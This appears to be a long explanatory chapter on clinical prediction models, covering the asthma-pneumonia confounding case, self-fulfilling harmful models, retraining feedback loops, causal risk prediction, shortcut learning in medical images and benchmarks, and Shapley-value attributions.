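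The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

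If the rules contained this pattern, the neural network had almost certainly learned it too. The team knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The team preferred a logistic regression model, despite its lower accuracy. That model had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

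About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is both readable and accurate. It has the form

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where g turns the probability of death into log odds. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the estimate, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees.

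The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves showed others that the original project had missed. Estimated risk was lower for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like patients with asthma, get care earlier and get more of it, but they had not confirmed this. Estimated risk was also lower for patients who had not had a blood urea nitrogen test, which can reveal kidney damage. Doctors probably don't order this test for patients who look healthy. Cancelling it for everyone else would lower their estimated risk without making them healthier.

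Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A treatment effect that points in the expected direction is much harder to spot. In the same model, risk rises with age, as expected, but jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might come from changes in health insurance and activity at retirement, and the second from doctors treating patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also be an artefact of the model. If doctors do treat the oldest patients less actively, some of the risk the model attributes to age comes from the doctors' decisions.

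### Repairing the model by hand

In an additive model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. The original team could have done much the same with their logistic regression.

However, the expert cannot work out from these records what curve to draw, and has to rely on medical knowledge or on data from elsewhere. Deleting the term gives asthmatic patients the same estimate as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous without prompt care. A better curve would show their risk without that care, but hardly any patients in the records went without it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana used the more extreme example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a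 certain heart disease. Its records contain no such patients who went without it, so no model trained on them can estimate what the aspirin does.

Leaving asthma out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The pneumonia records include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model without the asthma column can use these to identify many of the same patients. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana therefore advises keeping such features during training so that their effect is visible in one place, then editing the terms afterwards. He also points out that these patterns raise accuracy on the test set. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a correct repair may make the model look worse on that test.

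Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. An insurer estimating how many pneumonia patients will die, and how much money to set aside for the survivors, should leave the asthma term alone, because asthmatic patients will continue to get prompt care. The same term is dangerous in a model used to decide who gets that care.

### Harm that improves the AUROC

Caruana's colleagues caught the asthma problem before any hospital used the model. A hospital that uses such a model may expect to notice the mistake by checking whether the predictions remain accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this check can fail, because some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. They call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group has worse outcomes under the treatment policy based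 on the model than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once the hospital acts on it.

In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to continue treating only those who are likely to live longest. Researchers train a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

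To work out the effect on the AUROC, suppose there are 500 patients with each kind of tumour. Among patients with slow tumours, 70% survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Among those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with slow tumours | 350 | 350 |
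| 500 patients with fast tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Because the model has only two outputs, one for each kind of tumour, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast ones, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the preprint of their paper. Under the old policy these shares are 350/550 and 300/450, which average 0.65. Under the new policy they are 350/450 and 400/550, which average 0.75. The centre finds that its model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, although 100 more patients have died.

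Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating such patients. In their setting, if a treatment helps every group to some extent and a hospital reserves it for those with the best prognosis, the model's AUROC cannot fall, regardless of how well the model predicted on historical data.

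The AUROC can also fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose nobody used to get a drug that prevents heart attacks, and doctors now give it to the patients a model rates as high-risk. If the drug works, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's, and the model distinguishes the two groups less accurately. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUROC had fallen would lose a useful tool.

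Van Amsterdam and colleagues list all the cases for a treatment that doctors used to give to everyone or to no one.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
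| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because the new policy changes the treatment of only one group. A rise in the AUROC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, and the earlier policy shows which group's outcomes changed. This reasoning requires a single feature with two values and an unchanged mix of patients. Real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and the proofs don't cover policies in between. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm and advise against relying on it to evaluate new models. In their simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

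### Calibration before and after

The centre could have noticed the change by checking whether the model was still calibrated. If a model is calibrated, about 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive. The model predicted 40% for fast tumours, but only 20% of those patients survived under the new policy. However, a model can also lose calibration by improving outcomes, as it would with the preventive drug. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated only if, for each group, the treatment has not changed or has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

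That conclusion is too strong when a treatment has drawbacks besides its effect on the predicted outcome. In the invented example, the centre could have given radiotherapy only to patients with *fast* tumours. This would have spared 500 people the side effects without causing any more deaths, and the model would have stayed calibrated, with the same AUROC of 0.65. The same applies to the hip and knee replacements in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, because giving a patient's operation to someone else hardly affects whether that patient dies within the year.

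So neither measure can replace a comparison of outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the American and European drug regulators, whose guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is better, but other changes in the hospital can distort the comparison. They prefer cluster randomised trials, which give randomly chosen groups of caregivers access to the model. Such trials can take years, and doctors' habits and the mix of patients may have changed by the time the results come out. Where a trial isn't possible, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends analysing existing records as if they came from a trial. Researchers first describe the trial they would have liked to run, including what doctors should do when the model raises an alert, and then reproduce it as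 closely as they can.

### Retraining on the model's own results

When a model's predictions drift from the outcomes, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data, which can entrench the harm. If the cancer centre retrained its model, the estimated survival for patients with fast tumours would fall from 40% to 20%. The new model would be perfectly calibrated, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look even stronger.

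Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar loop with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The machine is scarce and risky, so a hospital in their hypothetical example offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't get the machine, and they die. After the model is retrained on records that include these deaths, its estimate for such patients is 0%. The machines may have improved enough to save them, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer uses the machines on such patients.

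Retraining can also undo a model's success. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A model retrained on these patients would learn to treat their warning signs as fairly harmless, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. If doctors then stopped responding to those signs, patients would be in danger again.

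The lung failure, sepsis and radiotherapy examples are illustrations, but there is also some evidence from practice. *When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)*, a review of predictions that influence what they predict, cites medical research in which expectations about resuscitation affected whether patients survived. It is difficult to establish how many patients would otherwise have lived. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* draws attention to patients who would have died anyway. If doctors stop treating such a patient because they expect the patient to die, their decision changes how the patient dies but not the outcome. The doctors still can't learn from the death whether their prediction was right.

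Hospitals can keep some of the data free of the model's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* suggests a hold-out group of patients who do not receive the treatment that the model recommends. That would help with the sepsis model, but doctors may find it hard to justify withholding a treatment they believe works. For the patients with lung failure, the hospital would have to do the opposite and treat some whom the model would exclude. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Those patients may be unusual, though, because doctors who ignore a prediction often have a reason, such as a patient who looks stronger than the records suggest.

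### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A model can avoid much of this trouble by predicting outcomes under a treatment policy that its makers state in advance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* describes models that estimate a separate risk for each possible decision, E[Y(1) | X] with treatment and E[Y(0) | X] without. Estimating both from past records requires that doctors' decisions did not depend on anything missing from the records that also affects the outcome. It also requires enough similar patients who received each option, and there were too few among the asthmatic patients and at the hospital with the aspirin rule.

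In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such models for heart attacks and strokes, using the records of four million people in Britain. Their running example is Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. She wants to know whether drugs that lower blood pressure would reduce her ten-year risk.

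| Model | Jane's risk on the drugs | Jane's risk off the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive model | 17.68% | 15.32% |
| Drug effect taken from trials, first visit | 12.79% | 17.25% |
| The same model three months later, blood pressure now 120 | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Drug effect from trials and blood pressure before treatment, both visits | 13.01% | 17.54% |

The ordinary model predicts a higher risk for patients who take the drugs because doctors prescribe them to people who are already in danger. Someone whose blood pressure is 140 on the drugs would have higher blood pressure without them. A patient who took the two figures as advice would refuse a treatment that protects her.

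Sperrin and colleagues' first remedy is to fix the drugs' coefficient at the effect found in randomised trials and estimate the other coefficients from the records. This puts Jane's two risks in the right order. But when she comes back, the drugs have lowered her blood pressure to 120, and the model counts their benefit twice, once through the coefficient and once through the lower blood pressure. The next model avoids this by always using her blood pressure from before treatment. Her estimates are then the same at both visits, as they should be if nothing else about her has changed.

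Jane might also lose weight or take a statin, and general medical records contain little about diets. Sperrin and colleagues therefore model each option through its effects on blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, using causal estimates from published studies. Fixing all the coefficients at these estimates made the predictions less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.005 instead of 0.001. Their final model restores the accuracy by using an ordinary predictive model to estimate the risk at the first visit and a causal model only for changes from there. It estimates Jane's risk at 16.88% if she changes nothing, 12.64% with statins and 10.74% if drugs bring her blood pressure down to 120.

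This approach assumes that two treatments with the same effect on a risk factor also have the same effect on the disease through that factor. Any other effects of a treatment have to be included separately.

The good calibration figures are also weak evidence that the causal part is right, because Sperrin and colleagues estimated the outcomes patients would have had under a different treatment using the same drug effects they had built into the models. When they tried a method that did not use those effects, the final model looked poorly calibrated. But that check was itself unreliable, because it depended heavily on a small number of patients. Under its assumptions, the estimated treatment effects were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that the records lack some of the reasons for doctors' decisions. The trials remain the main support for the causal part.

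Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute other psychiatrists' claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful. They reply that such models aim only to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, which is enough for questions like the insurer's. The underlying dispute is about how clinicians use the estimate, because a risk score meant only to inform them can easily end up determining who gets treatment.

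### Reading a prognosis without knowing the past treatment

Most models in use come without a stated treatment policy, so clinicians have to interpret the estimates themselves. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the same prediction supports opposite decisions. A doctor has a cancer patient who is predicted to live two months. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, an aggressive therapy might give this patient more time. If they received the most aggressive therapy available, it would be kinder to offer palliative care. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) had already warned about mistaken assumptions regarding the treatment behind a prediction.

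Nyberg and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational doctor who uses a model's prediction to learn how well a treatment works. In the simulation, survival in months is 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose, plus a little noise, and the true effect is one month per unit of dose. Past patients who weighed 80 kg received 12 units on average, so the model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months for a new patient of that weight. The doctor must give either 10 or 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if it adds more than five months.

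Suppose a doctor is certain that such patients used to get 30 units and has no firm opinion about the drug. The formula without the drug gives 4 months, so the doctor attributes the other 12 months to the 30 units, or 0.4 months per unit. Ten more units would then add only 4 months, so the doctor chooses the lower dose. The patient loses 10 months, although the model was accurate and the doctor's reasoning was sound. The simulated doctors were less certain, but some of those with wrong beliefs about past doses also did worse with the model than without it.

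The simulation also showed a benefit for doctors who knew how past patients had been treated but were wrong about the drug's effect. After seeing a prediction, they corrected their mistake and made better decisions. The data were artificial, with a simple linear relationship, and real doctors don't update their beliefs so precisely. Still, the results suggest that telling clinicians how past patients were treated could help them more than a small gain in the model's accuracy.

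TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for publications about clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. Readers of papers on the pneumonia models would have learned about the intensive care from such a description. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that the guideline does not require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow from them, might affect the model's performance once hospitals start to use it.

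## Shortcuts that hold only in the training data

Past treatment leaves traces in images as well as in records. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube that drains air from the chest, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model trained to recognise collapsed lungs can therefore score well by recognising tubes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large collections of chest X-rays when the researchers left out the images with these tubes. A diagnosis matters most for patients without a tube, because nobody has treated them yet.

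The drain is a shortcut, a correlate of the outcome that works in the training data and fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first systematic account of such failures, which researchers had previously studied under separate names. The paper's example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right.

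| Rule | Works on the training pictures | Works on new pictures of the same kind | Works when the shapes move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means a star | No | No | No |
| Memorise each training picture | Yes | No | No |
| Go by location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People would go by shape, but a standard network learns to go by location. Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data held out from training. Location works there too, so the test can't distinguish a model that uses location from one that uses shape, as intended.

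### Why training prefers the easy cue

The usual measure of error for classification is cross-entropy. For a single picture it equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Training changes the network in proportion to the slope of this error, and the slope with respect to the network's score for the correct class is p − 1. When the network is still guessing between two classes, p is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5. Once location has brought p to 0.99, the slope is −0.01, a fiftieth as steep. Learning about shape would now reduce the error so little that training hardly changes the network in that direction.

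A lot depends on which cue the network learns first. Geirhos and colleagues note that the standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, tends towards simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the network. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in a picture, could not have used location as a shortcut. Collecting more data seldom helps, because new data from the same sources usually contains the same shortcuts.

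Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans, of which 300 show pneumonia at one and 50 at the other. A model that scores each scan only by its hospital's pneumonia rate would have an AUROC of 0.72 on the combined scans, but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than chance.

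### Shortcuts and stable predictors

The stained fingers in the earlier example are hardly a shortcut, because they go with smoking in most places. An insurer could use them to predict lung cancer at a hospital that contributed no training data, whereas the metal token would be useless for prediction there. Neither helps someone who wants to prevent disease.

Whether a predictor is stable depends on what changes. The soap campaign turns stained fingers from a stable predictor into a shortcut, because they no longer predict anything afterward. A stable predictor can also mislead. Alex DeGrave, who studied X-ray models for COVID-19, gives the example of a model that detects from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have the disease. That association may well hold at other hospitals. But a doctor who has already taken the patient's age into account will count it twice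 if they assume the model found signs of disease in the lungs.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that a misleading correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. A network's output may not depend on the hospital or the scanner, even if researchers can identify them from its activations.

### X-ray models for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers could end up with all their positive images from one collection and all their negative ones from another. A model can then get every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes how DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated whether published models had done this. Most developers had released only instructions for building their models, so the team rebuilt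 them with small variations. This produced hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The models did well on held-out images from the original data, but their accuracy fell by half on images that stood in for new hospitals. The team also trained models on a second dataset, which came entirely from one region and should have been less confounded. Those models lost about as much accuracy on outside images.

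Such a drop doesn't show what failed to carry over to the new images, so the team looked at saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it matters to the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that radiographers use to mark left and right, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. To check the maps, the team used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive to a model and positive ones look negative. These edits usually changed the original models' predictions, so they must have altered something the models relied on. The team also swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on the markers.

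Swapping the markers provides the best evidence of how they affect the model's predictions, because the swap left the images of the patients' bodies unchanged. It doesn't test whether the markers cause COVID-19, but no experiment is needed to show that a letter on an X-ray can't cause the disease.

Changing the data affected the models far more than changing their architecture, which made little difference. Statistical corrections don't help when the source of an image and the diagnosis coincide perfectly, so DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. Janizek also warned that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many.

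### Knee X-rays and beer

The COVID-19 models were trained to detect a real disease. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately set a task that should be impossible, predicting from a knee X-ray whether someone avoids beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from a large American arthritis study, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

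The error is easy to spot here because nobody expects eating beans to change the knee. If the outcome had been something plausible, such as later heart disease, the same AUROC could easily have been mistaken for a discovery, and there would have been saliency maps to illustrate it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, notes that the diet models came with such maps, which were as spurious as the predictions.

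It is less certain which information the models used. X-ray machines differ between clinics, and if diets also differ between regions, a model could predict beer drinking by recognizing the machine. The models could also tell the year an X-ray was taken, though the researchers caution that being able to learn the year doesn't prove that a model uses it to predict diet. Some of the accuracy may come from sex or race, which are correlated with diet and may be visible in an image, but Brandon Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the problem goes beyond these.

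They conclude that deep learning "was designed for prediction, not hypothesis testing", and that claiming a discovery from such a model requires far more proof than its accuracy.

### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

DeGrave and his colleagues already suspected a shortcut when they looked at their saliency maps, and they had outside data to confirm it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading an explanation has no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which ones were there. For the task of estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from before puberty. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead. They did the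 same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers took images it had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how often the output switched to "before puberty". They treated a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue switched the output in this way more than 85% of the time, and as normal if such switches happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

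They then produced heat maps with four attribution methods and scored how similar the maps were. Two unrelated images score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 counts as highly similar. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for models with the tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, tagged image, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
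| Normal model, tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| The two models against each other, untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.39 to 0.64 |

Someone who suspects the tag and examines a tagged image will see the tag highlighted, but it is also highlighted for models that ignore it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71).

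The last row represents someone who has never thought of the tag and looks at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The scores are more ambiguous, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.42 for these two tasks, so the maps of the two models did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal version of the model to compare it with. Even with one, the difference wouldn't point to the tag, which isn't in the images. For the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

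They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it rarely raised false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, the faulty models looked like normal ones.

Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Different groups saw heat maps, TCAV results, the training images that most influenced the output, or no explanation. These are the median answers.

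| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. People who saw heat maps were less keen on the faulty model than people who saw nothing, but with a median of 3, they were undecided. Influential training images made people as doubtful about the normal model as about the faulty one.

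*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. Such a score could show that an explanation contains traces of a shortcut, but people may still miss them.

A heat map can also highlight the right place when the model is using the wrong feature. *Mask of Truth* covered parts of medical images and measured how the AUROC changed. The changes gave strong evidence of shortcuts with chest X-rays, but no sign of one with the eye photographs used to diagnose glaucoma. The heat maps highlighted the correct region of the eye, but the model could still have been relying on something there other than the disease.

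### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

When an audit finds a shortcut, the obvious next step is to remove it and retrain the model. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what this does when the data contain two shortcuts. They made pictures of cars and trained models to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of city cars had a city background, and 95% had a city object, such as a fire hydrant, next to them. The same held for country cars with country backgrounds and objects such as cows. The two cues were independent, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of pictures.

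One remedy they tested balances the data so that a cue no longer predicts the type of car. The table shows the model's accuracy on pictures with the usual mix of cues, and how many percentage points that accuracy drops when cues are misleading.

| Training | Accuracy | Loss, misleading background | Loss, misleading object | Loss, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
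| Balanced for the object | 93.1% | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| Balanced for the background | 92.6% | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the objects removed the object shortcut but made the model almost four times as dependent on the background. The background still gave the right answer for most of the training pictures, so training still did little to make the model learn about cars. An auditor who checked only for the object shortcut would have considered the repair a success.

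Balancing the data for both cues works, but it lowers accuracy a lot. Doing this by discarding pictures until all four combinations of right and misleading cues are equally common leaves only about 1% of the data. Li and colleagues got better results by training several final layers on the same network, each on pictures altered in a different way, and another layer that estimates how much weight to give each. This reached 96.7% accuracy and lost only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. However, developers have to know which kinds of shortcut to alter. Some methods try to infer the shortcuts from what a network learns first, but in this experiment the network relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data and about equally on both cues after two. Depending on when they made the inference, these methods suppressed one cue and strengthened the other.

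The researchers found the same pattern with a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, many pictures of cardboard boxes carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 26.7 points on boxes and fell by an average of 10.7 points overall. Training on pictures with altered textures, a common remedy for models that ignore shape, made one model slightly more dependent on the watermark. The watermark affected even models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, probably because those collections also contain watermarked boxes.

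The same thing happened with the knee X-rays. When the researchers removed differences between clinics and manufacturers, the models used other patterns, and their accuracy barely fell. The pneumonia models in the previous section had a similar problem, since without the asthma column they could have used wheezing instead.

Removing a shortcut sometimes works. In a study described by Physics World, covering the labels on X-rays raised the AUROC for detecting abnormalities from 0.844 to 0.857. A model given only the labels had reached 0.638, so the labels could serve as a shortcut. But if one hospital's patients really do differ from another's, forcing a model to ignore everything that distinguishes the hospitals can discard medical information along with the shortcut, according to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*.

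### Medical and language models in 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but larger ones also take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), researchers at Microsoft tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on medical benchmarks. The models often answered questions about images correctly even after the researchers removed the images.

*MIRAGE* (2026) measured how much images contribute to multimodal models' accuracy on benchmarks. For every model and benchmark tested, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Some of the accuracy without images comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained a small language model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and human radiologists,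 which luck can't explain.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that make this possible. Across 13 configurations of open models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the image, the question and the answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with the options alone. The text of a medical question often contains legitimate evidence, so these figures don't show how much of the accuracy comes from shortcuts. The researchers therefore edited questions, including 306 in which the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, as it often is in badly written exams. Rewriting the options to remove this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, as one would expect if they had been using length to choose.

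Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions that they describe as having fewer shortcuts. Without the image, the models answered only 5.2% of these correctly, well below chance. Presumably the selection favoured questions whose text misleads these particular models, so a different model might still find usable cues.

Models that process only images can still learn which hospital an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports a test of 20 large tissue-image models on images from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. When the testers made the centre correlate with the diagnosis, classifiers built on these models made more errors as technical differences between centres became easier to detect.

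Training tasks for language models that search the web can contain shortcuts. Developers want the models to practise long searches that combine many clues. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) lists ways such a task can turn out to be easy: a single clue may identify the answer, one page may confirm several clues at once, the question may contain a phrase that leads straight to a later step, or the model may already know the answer. A correct answer is then weak evidence of the model's ability to search.

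Researchers know much less about how networks carry out a shortcut internally. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies chest X-ray models, says that shortcut learning is established but its mechanism is not. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps to look for several shortcuts at once, then alters the highlighted regions to see whether the model's performance changes. This is a stronger test than inspecting the maps, because it checks whether those regions affect the output.

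It still doesn't show whether relying on the region is a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that one question may ask about a chest tube, while in another the tube gives away the diagnosis. They therefore treat whatever their software flags as a candidate shortcut, and they had experts review a sample of the edits.

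## What feature attributions measure

The plots in the renewal simulation came from SHAP, which divides a model's output for one case among the features of that case. It uses a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

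Imagine that the features become known one at a time, in random order, and that the output changes with each arrival. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it arrives, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before i.

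Shapley proved that this is the only formula for which the shares add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and, when two games are combined, the shares combine in the same way. Calculating the values exactly requires v for every possible set of features, which means over a million sets for 20 features, so SHAP usually estimates them. For models built from decision trees, it can calculate them exactly and quickly.

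Shapley's proof takes the value function v as given. Computing v for a predictive model involves leaving out some of its inputs, but most models can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what to put in their place.

### Filling in the missing features

The missing values can be filled in two ways. Independent filling-in takes them from randomly chosen cases in the data, whatever the known features are, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Conditional filling-in takes them only from cases that match the known features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The two agree when the features are independent of each other.

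*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ otherwise. Its example model is f = x₁, which ignores the other input, x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. The calculation for a case where both are 1 is as follows.

| | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
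| Output with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit for x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

With conditional filling-in, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ raises the output by 0.5 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second. It therefore gets half the credit, although the model never uses it.

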